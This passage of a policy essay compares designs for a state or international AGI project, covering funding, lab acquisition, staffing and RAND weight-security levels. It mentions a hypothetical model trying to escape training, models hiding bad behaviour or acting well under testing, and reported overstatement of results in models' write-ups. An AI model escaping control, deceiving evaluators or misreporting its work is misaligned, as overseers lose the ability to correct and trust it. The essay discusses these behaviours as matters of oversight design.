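At each decision point, the technical team must present a safety case, and the board must approve it by a supermajority. The project stops unless the team can show that continuing is safe, whereas under most labs' frameworks a lab acts when tests reveal a danger. Google DeepMind also asks for a safety case, but only before broad release.

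The third and most important feature is the board. Congress would give it legal power to forbid the training of a larger model or the use of a new one for research. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing members as the United States does for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons sites. The president picks up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, but the AGI board's decisions would bind the project.

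She doesn't specify the size of the supermajority. With five members and a two-thirds rule, approval would take four votes, so three members of the president's party couldn't approve a model alone, and any two members could block one. But she also doesn't say whether the president could dismiss members. If the president could do so at will, the board would be a weak check on a president who wanted a model approved quickly. Finding members may also be hard, because many of the people who best understand frontier models would already be working for the project.

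The fourth feature is a split between internal auditors and a risk-monitoring team. The auditors check whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. The risk-monitoring team estimates how likely each type of disaster is at every checkpoint. It has no say in how much risk the project should accept, because people who want to go ahead have a reason to describe the risk as small. A 1983 National Research Council report on risk assessment in the federal government recommended a clear distinction between measuring and managing risk, but not separate staff for each. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify having them.

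A geopolitics division would track foreign progress separately from the teams building AGI, so that the builders can't exaggerate the Chinese threat to justify moving faster. It would also plan for crises, including the theft of model weights and a coup by people inside the project. A verification project, perhaps at Sandia, would develop ways to check whether countries are keeping to a treaty that limits AI. There would also be a plan for automated research, with a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the work. Hastings-Woodhouse reckons that if research went 30 times faster, it could need at least 30 times as many hours of human review.

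### One alarming test result

Suppose an engineer finds, halfway through a training run, that the model has tried to break out of its training environment. The engineer goes to the duty officer, the only other person needed to stop the run. The duty officer has had no contact with the model during the shift, in case it has become persuasive enough to talk its overseers out of stopping it.

The run halts, and an emergency message goes to the president and the relevant teams at the same time. Within an hour, the engineer gives the auditors and risk monitors a written justification. If they think the threat is credible, the case reaches the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours.

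The board can then extend the pause or allow training to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a supermajority for certain decisions, including resuming training. To restart, the technical team needs a safety case that explains what happened and why it won't lead to disaster. A quick fix may not be enough, since training a model not to show bad behaviour can teach it to hide it. If managers had dismissed the warning early on, the engineer could have taken it to the dissent panel.

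If the board concludes that there is no safe way forward for some time, the geopolitics division takes over the diplomacy. It has a prepared plan to tell China about the pause, ideally with evidence that China can verify, and to start negotiating a treaty. The president can also order a halt at any point, for example because a rival is threatening war. That order also goes through the duty officer, because the data centres are cut off from outside networks.

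In August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, the company's leaders had the final say on what to do. In this design, the project's leaders can't overrule the board. That is an improvement, but a spy or a disgruntled employee could also stop the run. Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause and the watchdogs must answer quickly. Which version is better depends on whether a model could do irreversible damage before the watchdogs answered, which nobody knows yet.

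The bigger difficulty is that the board may never see a convincing safety case. Models can behave well because they detect that they are being tested, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's. She concludes that pauses are likely. A government that followed her rules could therefore pay for an enormous project that was paused much of the time. Legislators who had funded it to beat China would probably be tempted to weaken the board.

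### Other ways to organise it

Hastings-Woodhouse starts from a single American project. Other proposals differ on who belongs, who votes, who pays and who decides on release.

| Design | Who takes part | Who votes | Who pays | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public lab beside private ones | US government, with companies outside | No outside votes | Taxpayers | Officials for public models, companies for their own |
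| Nationalised OpenAI and Anthropic | US government, with local or regional owners of the computing | No formula given | Taxpayers, and users' fees for computing | Not specified |
| Allied partnership | US, allies and companies | US decides after consulting the others | Governments, companies and investors | US government |
| International project | Nine founding countries, and others that join | Countries, by shareholding | Shareholders | Two-thirds of votes and of founders |
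| Open global investment | Private companies and investors worldwide | Shareholders, by class of share | Mostly private investors | The company, unless the host government objects |

#### Public labs

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the US government should build its own data centres and models while private labs continue operating. They also want to regulate the private companies like utilities. A chipmaker might be barred from owning a model developer, much as American law once barred railways from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried. Cloud companies would have to serve all customers on equal terms.

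Their first argument is that public AI would produce more innovation, because its researchers could work on national needs without having to profit from the results. They also want the government to depend less on a few companies. A government with its own models can walk away from a bad contract, and no single executive can cut off its access. If AI does become extremely dangerous, they would also rather have accountable officials encounter it first, in a classified facility, than employees of a company that wants to sell it.

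Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to hire AI experts directly, because agencies that outsource can't judge what they are buying. The contractor-run laboratory, by contrast, exists largely because people thought the government was bad at hiring such experts. Both points can be right, and a public lab would need competitive pay as well as in-house knowledge. Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, complains in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) that position papers calling for public AI often describe the industry as it was six months earlier. The idea of public AI has lasted anyway. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) responds to the commentator Ezra Klein, who had just proposed a government model to compete with private ones.

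*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes splitting each failed company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight. The data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated fees. The labs would stop pursuing AGI and limit training according to its cost and public benefit.

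They would also bring salaries into line with the civil service and let unhappy researchers leave. That is an odd fit with the national laboratories they admire, most of which use contractors and so avoid civil-service pay. The policy might work if the AI business had collapsed and researchers had few better offers, but it would work badly if even one rich private lab survived.

#### Projects with allies

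In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield models his proposed allied partnership on the F-35 fighter programme. Lockheed Martin leads that programme, allies share the cost, and how much a country contributes affects its access to the technology and its place in the queue. Belfield concedes that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

The partnership would start with a pilot in which governments would commit to buying the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster in the United States and train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would invest more and later incorporate the remaining private and national projects. Members could use the finished model over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country could hold copies of the weights under inspection, much as power stations receive enriched uranium.

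Allies would have no formal vote. Their influence would come from being able to leave, and some would be hard to replace because the chip supply chain depends on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's rankings, and feasibility matters most because the project can't deliver the other advantages unless the partnership forms.

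Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving allies real voting power in the project. Its model is Intelsat, an international consortium that built a satellite network and gave countries votes roughly in proportion to their investment. The paper is a work in progress and tentatively favours an international project, though two other Forethought researchers doubted in 2024 that a single Western project was wise.

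The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their role in making chips. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing labs to do the work. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that refrain from training frontier models without permission. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries could vote.

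The United States could therefore settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or setting the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52/77 of those votes, or 67.5 percent, just over two-thirds. The founders' consent would then be the only check on Washington, and the draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves it out. This is probably an oversight, but such a treaty would give the allies much less than the proposal promises.

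The proposal also has physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If technically possible, each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model weights, and nobody could decrypt the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought doesn't explain whether one founder, such as New Zealand, could use the switches alone and stop the whole project.

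#### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to one or more private companies and letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government would set the safety rules and could block a product or halt development. In return it would promise not to seize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign investors to sell.

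Bostrom prefers this to a national or international project partly because much of it already exists. Courts and investors understand company law, whereas a new treaty organisation could take years to set up and might fail under pressure. Private investors would pay for most of it, and the current labs would have less reason to resist. The company and the government would split power, and each could check the other. Foreign rivals could share in the profits, which might make them a little less eager to race or to sabotage the leader.

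Bostrom also argues that open investment is fairer than an American project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's population, shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). He estimates that the coefficient for world share ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92, which is still extremely unequal but slightly less so.

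That comparison works better for profits than for control, because selling stock to people around the world doesn't guarantee them a say in decisions, as Anthropic's share structure shows. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote and special shares, which might go to founders and other key parties, carry 1,000. If 1 percent of the shares were special, they would carry 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely held.

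The United States' promise not to seize a company is also weak, since a later Congress could break it. Bostrom suggests placing data centres abroad and fitting American ones with a lock that lets them run only while a minimum number of countries send regular signed messages. If the United States broke its promise, a large enough group of countries could stop the company by withholding their messages, but no country could do so alone.

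He accepts that rival powers would probably still build their own AI, and that ordinary rule-making would be too slow if AI improved very quickly. In that case he would put officials inside the company or set up a board to monitor it continuously. The company would then look a lot like the state-steered labs of 2026, but with better procedures and more foreign shareholders.

### The functions left open

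None of these designs clearly assigns all six functions.

| Design | Functions left open |
|---|---|
| Contractor-run laboratory | A safety checker independent of the sponsoring agency |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's project | Who pays, and who guards the weights |
| Public lab beside private ones | Who checks the public models, who can stop them, and who guards the weights |
| Nationalised OpenAI and Anthropic | Who checks safety, who can stop the work, and who guards the weights |
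| Allied partnership | Who can stop the work if the US government won't, and who answers to the public in allied countries |
| International project | Who checks safety, and who answers to the public |
| Open global investment | Who checks safety, and who guards the weights |

The proposals leave out a safety checker more often than any other role. Forethought's proposal has members agree on a safety policy by a two-thirds vote but doesn't say who would test whether the project follows it. Bostrom leaves testing to government rules, which he treats as a separate subject. The board and risk monitors that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could fill this gap in most of the other designs. They don't depend on state ownership, so Congress could also give a similar board power over private labs.

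Her own project has different gaps. She calls for heavy investment in protecting the model weights but puts no one in charge of protecting them. She asks for a plan against a coup but otherwise sets aside the danger that the project's leaders could use AGI to take power.

Deciding who holds the weights is hardest when several countries need protection from each other. If the weights were split into encrypted parts, as Forethought suggests, a thief who stole only one part could not use it. Bostrom mentions moving weights abroad to make seizure harder, but a complete copy in a second country would give spies another place to steal it from.

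## Money, computing power and staff

Any of these projects would need money, chips and researchers on the scale the leading labs have now. A government as rich as the American one could find the money and the chips, though the chips cost far more than they did a few years ago. Researchers are harder to secure because they can leave.

### What companies spend, and what governments have spent

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own many of the data centres that train and run frontier AI. In October 2026 they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter alone they spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Most of this money goes to chips and server sites, and some to other things such as Amazon's warehouses, according to Financial Times figures summarised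 by the Ukrainian site Finance.ua.

People who want a state project usually compare it to the atomic bomb or the moon landings. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) put peak spending at 0.4 percent of US output for the Manhattan Project and 0.8 percent for NASA during the Apollo programme.

| Programme | Billions of dollars a year | Share of US output |
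|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled to today's economy | 122 | 0.4% |
| All federal research, fiscal 2025 | 192 | 0.6% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo, scaled to today's economy | 244 | 0.8% |
| Four technology companies' capital spending, 2026 | 720–740 | 2.4% |

All the shares are based on output of about $30.5 trillion, the figure behind Berg and Ho's numbers. The economy has grown since they wrote, so the last share is slightly too high. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts both historical programmes at about 0.4 percent of output a year, probably because it counts only Apollo, not the rest of NASA.

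The four companies are therefore spending about three times what NASA did at its peak, relative to the economy. A state project wouldn't have to match that total, because the companies build rival systems, serve paying customers and put some of their data centres abroad. Congress could also appropriate very large sums. For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $1.5 trillion for defence, $445 billion more than the year before, as Buntz (2026) reports in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*. That increase would cover about 60 percent of what the four companies are spending.

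But the White House has been trying to cut research. Federal research funding fell from $202.3 billion in fiscal 2024 to an estimated $192.2 billion in 2025, and the president asked for $181.4 billion for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). Congress gave all five main research agencies more than he requested. He has again asked for a sharp reduction for 2027, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, though that request includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers, about what Amazon spends in two days.

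Private investment may not continue at this rate either. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after paying for their investments in the third quarter of 2025, but were short by $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest fundraising round from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion. If investors stopped funding AI labs, the US government would be one of very few organisations able to keep paying.

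### How large a model a national project could train

Berg and Ho estimate that a US national project could finish a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed, and 500 times as many as the largest run they knew of in July 2025.

They reach the estimate in two ways. In the first, the government spends as much of national output as NASA did at its peak, $244 billion a year for three years. Hardware takes 80 percent of the money, and each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power every year. The total is worth

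0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) ≈ $779 billion

at 2025 chip prices. That buys about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second. If the chips run for 100 days at 40 percent of their capacity, and less precise arithmetic doubles their speed, they complete about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

In the second, the government pools the AI chips that American companies would own anyway. Berg and Ho project that this pool would be equivalent to 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure lies between the two results.

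The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could get it, because companies had already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. Even if power plants couldn't be built any faster, merging the companies' computing power would give the largest project four or five times as much.

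The budget in this estimate no longer looks extraordinary. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion this year. SpaceX, which now owns the AI lab xAI, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua. That is more than Berg and Ho budgeted for a year of the whole national project. So a government would now add more by pooling chips that several companies already have than by paying for chips.

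The estimate doesn't include the disruption from pooling these chips, which are already in use. Anthropic took in about $17 billion from customers in the third quarter, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), and a 100-day run on every available chip would cut many of those customers off. The 2027 date has also slipped, because the first calculation needs three years of spending and nobody has started a project. Berg and Ho add that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips, and that a very large run needs smaller experiments first. Those experiments take time regardless of funding and depend on researchers who know which ones to try.

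### The price of buying a lab

A government in a hurry might prefer to buy a lab that already works. Anthropic now has a public price. It raised more than $107 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). On December 4 the shares closed at $126, which made the company worth about $1.66 trillion, as *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) reports. Set against a year of federal research spending, that is

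$1,660 billion ÷ $192.2 billion ≈ 8.6 years.

The true price might be higher. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Is a Must-Own Stock* (2026) values the company at $2.26 trillion, counting shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. That is nearly 12 years of federal research spending. Seizing the lab wouldn't save much, because the Constitution normally entitles owners to market value. Buying when the share price is low might save more. The shares fell as low as $73.85 during their first seven days of trading, which valued Anthropic at a little under $1 trillion, or about five years of federal research spending.

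OpenAI's latest valuation is $1.25 trillion, so the two labs together would cost about as much as the federal government spends on research in 15 years. Google DeepMind has no separate valuation because it is part of Alphabet.

This comparison gives a sense of scale, but it overstates the loss to taxpayers, because the government would own a valuable company that it could sell again. The government would also take on the company's spending commitments. Anthropic has promised to spend about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and expects to spend $451.6 billion of that before the end of 2030, according to finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026). Revenue from customers currently helps to pay for this. A government that turned the lab over to secret research would lose much of that revenue and still owe the money.

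Paying for Anthropic's computing would cost the government much less than buying the company. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $39 billion, or a fifth of the federal research budget. The shares cost so much more because investors are paying for decades of expected profit, which a state project might not want. But the government would still need to find the chips. Demand is so high that Anthropic took a $5 billion charge in the same quarter for hardware it had bought at a premium. The government could use priority orders to get chips first, but that would leave fewer for the labs.

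### Whether a public stake brings control

Two proposals would give the public a share of the labs without the government having to buy it. The first, from Senator Bernie Sanders, is a one-time tax of 50 percent, which companies would pay in their own stock. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the public should own a share because the labs built their models from the writing, art and research of millions of people, mostly without asking or paying them. Newsday reports that the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales.

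Under Bernie Sanders' plan, companies would pay in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a public fund, leaving its existing owners with half the company. Those owners include pension funds and ordinary people's retirement accounts, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out. Supporters writing for the LPE Project estimate that the fund would hold $7 trillion, equal to about 36 years of federal research spending, at no direct cost to taxpayers.

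Unlike most plans for a public wealth fund, Sanders's is meant to give the government power over the companies. The government would get voting shares and as many seats on each board as the other owners. Half the shareholder votes are enough to block almost any decision, and at a company with scattered shareholders they are usually enough to win one, because many small owners never vote. On an evenly split board, however, neither side can pass anything without the other. The government would therefore have a strong veto over a dangerous release but much less ability to choose what the researchers work on.

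Anthropic would be a special case because its founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes. If that arrangement survived and the government received ordinary shares, the government would own half of Anthropic but cast only about a quarter of the votes. The law would have to override the company's charter to give Sanders what he wants.

It is also unclear how much the bill would cover. Axios reads its definition of AI business as including data centres and robotics, which would bring in Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX. Fortune (2026) reports that companies would have to separate their AI work from everything else, so that the public would own half of only the AI business. Google uses AI throughout its search engine, and it isn't obvious how the two could be separated. Fortune thinks the bill is unlikely to become law.

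The LPE Project piece argues that the fund could regularly sell shares to raise money without losing its influence. That works for a while, but once its stake fell well below half, the other owners could outvote it unless the law protected its board seats.

OpenAI's reported offer is far smaller. The company would donate 1 to 5 percent of its shares to the government, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, and it wants its rivals to do the same. Anthropic was reportedly not taking part in such talks. When the Financial Times first reported the offer in July, 5 percent of OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion, as Avcioglu (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*. At the November valuation, the same stake would be worth $62.5 billion. The arrangement would probably need congressional approval,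 according to Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*.

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would not give the US government control, even if the shares carried votes, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors. The terms of a stake matter more than its size. For example, the government's single golden share in US Steel gives it vetoes that 5 percent of OpenAI would not.

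A small public stake could even give a lab more influence over the government. Kalash thinks a lab might accept one as political insurance, since giving up some equity may cost less than an antitrust case or tough regulation. A government that profits when OpenAI's shares rise has a reason to regulate OpenAI less strictly. Kalash would therefore attach strict conditions to any public stake, including no exemption from antitrust or liability law and no automatic rescue if the company fails. He also describes states receiving shares in return for public support, as India may do by taking a small stake in Sarvam AI, a domestic developer. This arrangement makes more sense for a government that has computing power to offer than for one that has to get it from companies.

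### A lab that falls behind

The blogger jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that if a government bought or seized a frontier lab, the lab could soon fall behind the frontier. The argument draws on a few years of technical work inside a frontier lab.

A steel mill can keep running under new management because its production process is well established, but frontier labs have no settled method for developing models. Researchers often can't explain why one experiment worked and another failed, and much of what they know about training large models is unwritten and spread among specialists in different parts of the process. A government can seize a lab's chips, model weights and code and give them to a friendlier company. That company would know how to use the chips, but might struggle to fit the lab's methods into its own systems.

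Researchers can leave a lab and take their knowledge with them. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so they can join a rival immediately. Many of the most important researchers are already rich, and a good number chose their employer for its mission. Rebuilding such a team is difficult even with a lot of money. Meta offered researchers from rival labs pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it still hadn't caught up when jhallard wrote in early 2026.

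In the essay's invented scenario, the government forces Anthropic to hand over a model, which is out of date within a few months. The government then demands the newest model, finds that it refuses some military tasks, and compels the company to train a version that will do them. The staff comply but stop working late, and the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people quit within a month. Managers spend their time reorganising, and investors start to worry that the state will take the company's technology. Anthropic then struggles to raise money for the computing power it has ordered. The government guarantees the orders in exchange for board seats and more classified work, which slow the lab further. Customers leave for better models.

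Part of this argument has been tested, and it did badly. According to jhallard, open conflict with the government and a few prominent departures should be enough to frighten investors. In 2026 the administration threatened Anthropic, blacklisted it and had two of its models taken offline. Yet Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from about $1.4 billion to about $17 billion in a year, and the company later sold more shares than it had planned, at a higher price. Investors may not have believed that the government would go through with a takeover, but the conflict itself did not drive them away.

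The claim about staff is still untested, because nobody forced Anthropic to retrain a model. The limited evidence supports it, since employee pressure helped reverse Sam Altman's firing in 2023. A government would have more power than OpenAI's board had, but it can't make people work hard, so a lab can lose its lead even if nobody resigns.

### Pay, clearances and citizenship

The highest salary on the main federal pay scale is just under $200,000 a year. OpenAI gave its employees $2.6 billion in stock in the third quarter of 2026, according to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine. At that rate it would give out $10.4 billion a year, more than the 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university computer science.

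The government could afford the total wage bill of a frontier AI lab. Anthropic has about 5,000 employees, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*. Paying each of them $1 million a year would cost $5 billion, less than 3 percent of federal research spending. To pay staff that much, the government would need Congress to exempt them from the civil-service pay scale, or would have to hire them through a contractor, as most of the national laboratories do. But a state lab couldn't offer shares, which have made many researchers rich.

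Pay also varies enormously among researchers. By jhallard's estimate, a researcher in the top 1 percent may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th percentile. Few legislators would want to defend a public salary of that size. The White House wants to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million in 2027 and add 34 staff posts for AI work, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The proposed budget would cover only one or two of Meta's larger pay packages.

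Some researchers would join a state project for less pay. OpenAI attracted excellent people in its early years as a nonprofit, when it could offer them little financial upside. A state project might do the same if researchers believed in its purpose, although it would be at a disadvantage if it began by coercing their employer.

Security clearance would also rule out some staff. American agencies normally clear only US citizens. A non-citizen with a rare skill can sometimes get limited access, but not to top-secret material. Even citizens waited about eight months on average for a top-secret clearance in 2024, which is a long time in this field.

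The citizenship rule matters because so much of the talent comes from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures don't show how many could get a clearance, since some foreign graduates will have become citizens and conference authors aren't a perfect match for lab staff. But a project that hired only people it could clear would lose a large part of the field, and Chinese-born researchers would probably face the longest checks.

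A project could limit clearances to the people who handle model weights or the most sensitive methods, and let everyone else work as they do now. But colleagues could then no longer talk freely about the same model, which is a serious loss when so much of the knowledge is shared in conversation. The government could also use visas to steer foreign researchers, by speeding up applications from cooperative labs and delaying the others. In jhallard's view, interfering with visas might do more damage than seizing chips. A researcher who can't stay in the United States may work for a foreign competitor instead.

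### If AI does the research

These obstacles matter less if the labs stop needing so many people. The labs are trying hard to automate their research, and jhallard accepts that this could undo much of the argument. Two hundred irreplaceable researchers are very hard to coerce, but fifteen executives in charge of automated research are much easier because a government can replace them, regulate them or hold them personally liable. A patient government might then take control without wrecking the lab.

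METR's findings from November 2026 make this look plausible. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. On its tests, mostly of software work, that length was about an hour in March 2025. It is now up to 27 hours for public models, on harder tasks with answers that testers can check. The length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach a month of work in under ten months and a year of work in under two years. METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation.

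Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could come up with a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have thought of it.

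The test was small, with one method and a handful of models, and at the current pace it may soon be out of date. Still, the two sets of results are consistent. AI is taking over the work of carrying out ideas faster than the work of coming up with good ones. A state project in 2027 might need far fewer engineers than a lab did in 2025 but still depend on a few dozen people with unusual judgement, each of whom would have more bargaining power than before. Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold for automated research doesn't contradict this, because the announcement wasn't based on what current models had done.

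Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. A government that had lost the lab's best researchers would have trouble noticing these overstatements. It would still need people skilled enough to catch false claims, even if it no longer needed them to do the experiments.

Automating AI research would change what a state has to acquire. If AI agents do most of the research, a government could get more of it done by buying or requisitioning chips. But it would also need the best models, which belong to the labs. jhallard recounts that xAI staff used Claude to write software until Anthropic cut off their access, and a state project could be just as dependent on a lab's model. Seizing a model might not be enough if it refused the work, as Claude does in the scenario.

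Waiting for automation could also mean paying more for the labs. OpenAI's valuation rose by 47 percent between March and November 2026, and Anthropic's shares rose by 46 percent in the five trading days to December 3, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026). Share prices can fall just as fast. But if automation goes as well as investors hope, the labs will become more expensive to buy as they become easier to run without their researchers.

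## Security, secrecy and the concentration of power

A foreign spy agency could avoid the cost of developing a frontier model by copying a lab's model weights. The need to prevent such theft is one of the main arguments for a state project, because governments have much more experience than companies of protecting secrets from other governments. But these security measures also prevent journalists, academics and most members of Congress from finding out what a project is doing, which makes it easier for the project's leaders to misuse it.

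### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into it. According to RAND (2024), someone who steals them needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and chips to run the model. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a model at the time cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief can also run the model without its safeguards, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out, and the developer can't take the copy back.

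A hostile state that stole a frontier model would also gain time. Dario Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If China stole the newest American model, it would close that gap at once, though it would still need the chips to run the model widely and the skill to build the next one. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader facing a completely hostile rival can be only as cautious as its lead allows. A leader that expects a theft therefore has less room for caution than its lead suggests.

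### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, some from national security agencies and frontier labs, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SL), each of which should stop stronger attackers than the previous level.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
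| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Regular software updates and a second login step |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Far fewer people with access, and two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Weights stored in isolation, hardware limits on outgoing data, and four layers |
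| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a disconnected network, top-secret handling, and eight layers |

If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of beating each layer and the layers are independent, the chance of beating all of them is 25 percent for two layers, about 6 percent for four (0.5⁴) and 0.4 percent for eight (0.5⁸). But a forgotten copy of the weights on an ordinary server would let the attacker avoid all eight.

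Model weights take up terabytes, which also helps the defender. If a model fills 2 terabytes and the hardware lets only 1 megabyte a second leave the storage system, copying it takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, which would give guards a good chance of noticing. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others considered them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

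RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. In its view, off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Intelligence agencies also have classified knowledge of what foreign hackers can do, which a company can't get on its own. The experts agreed least about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of a standard for data centres at the top level, appeared in May 2026.

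### Where the labs stand

OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or just below it, according to two people who described security assessments to the Financial Times. Reuters could not confirm the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). If the ratings are right, the labs can stop most criminals but not a capable foreign intelligence service. Anthropic has announced that it reached its threshold for automated research, so it would be at least one level short of the protection its 2025 policy promised for that stage.

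Anthropic has started working to narrow the gap. On November 30 it announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, partly to protect the weights better. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and begun replacing outside software with its own, Mathur reports. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. He may extend it if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

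Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of the lead over China that Amodei describes, so this is a real sacrifice. It also counts against the view that competition always keeps a lab from slowing down. But RAND expected some of the top security measures to take years, and Anthropic alone will decide whether its security is good enough to resume.

### One target or several

In a paper for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson expect a single Western project to be harder to steal from than several labs, other things being equal. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and access to the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign states would attack it harder, and perhaps earlier, before its defences were ready. If the project grew large enough, its extra staff and buildings could give attackers more ways in than the separate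 labs had.

To use invented numbers, if four labs each face an independent 10 percent chance of theft, the chance that at least one loses its weights is about 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴). A merged project is less likely to suffer a theft as long as the extra attention it attracts doesn't raise its own chance above 34 percent. However, a thief who robbed the merged project would always get the country's best model, while one who robbed the weakest of the four labs would get a less capable one.

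Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep weights away from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive. It also points out that the government could protect several labs itself, or set a high standard and make the labs pay to meet it. That seems right, and it weakens the security case for a merger, because the labs can get the government expertise they need without a common owner. The case for one project would be much stronger if that expertise were too scarce to protect more than one site.

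### Guarding ideas

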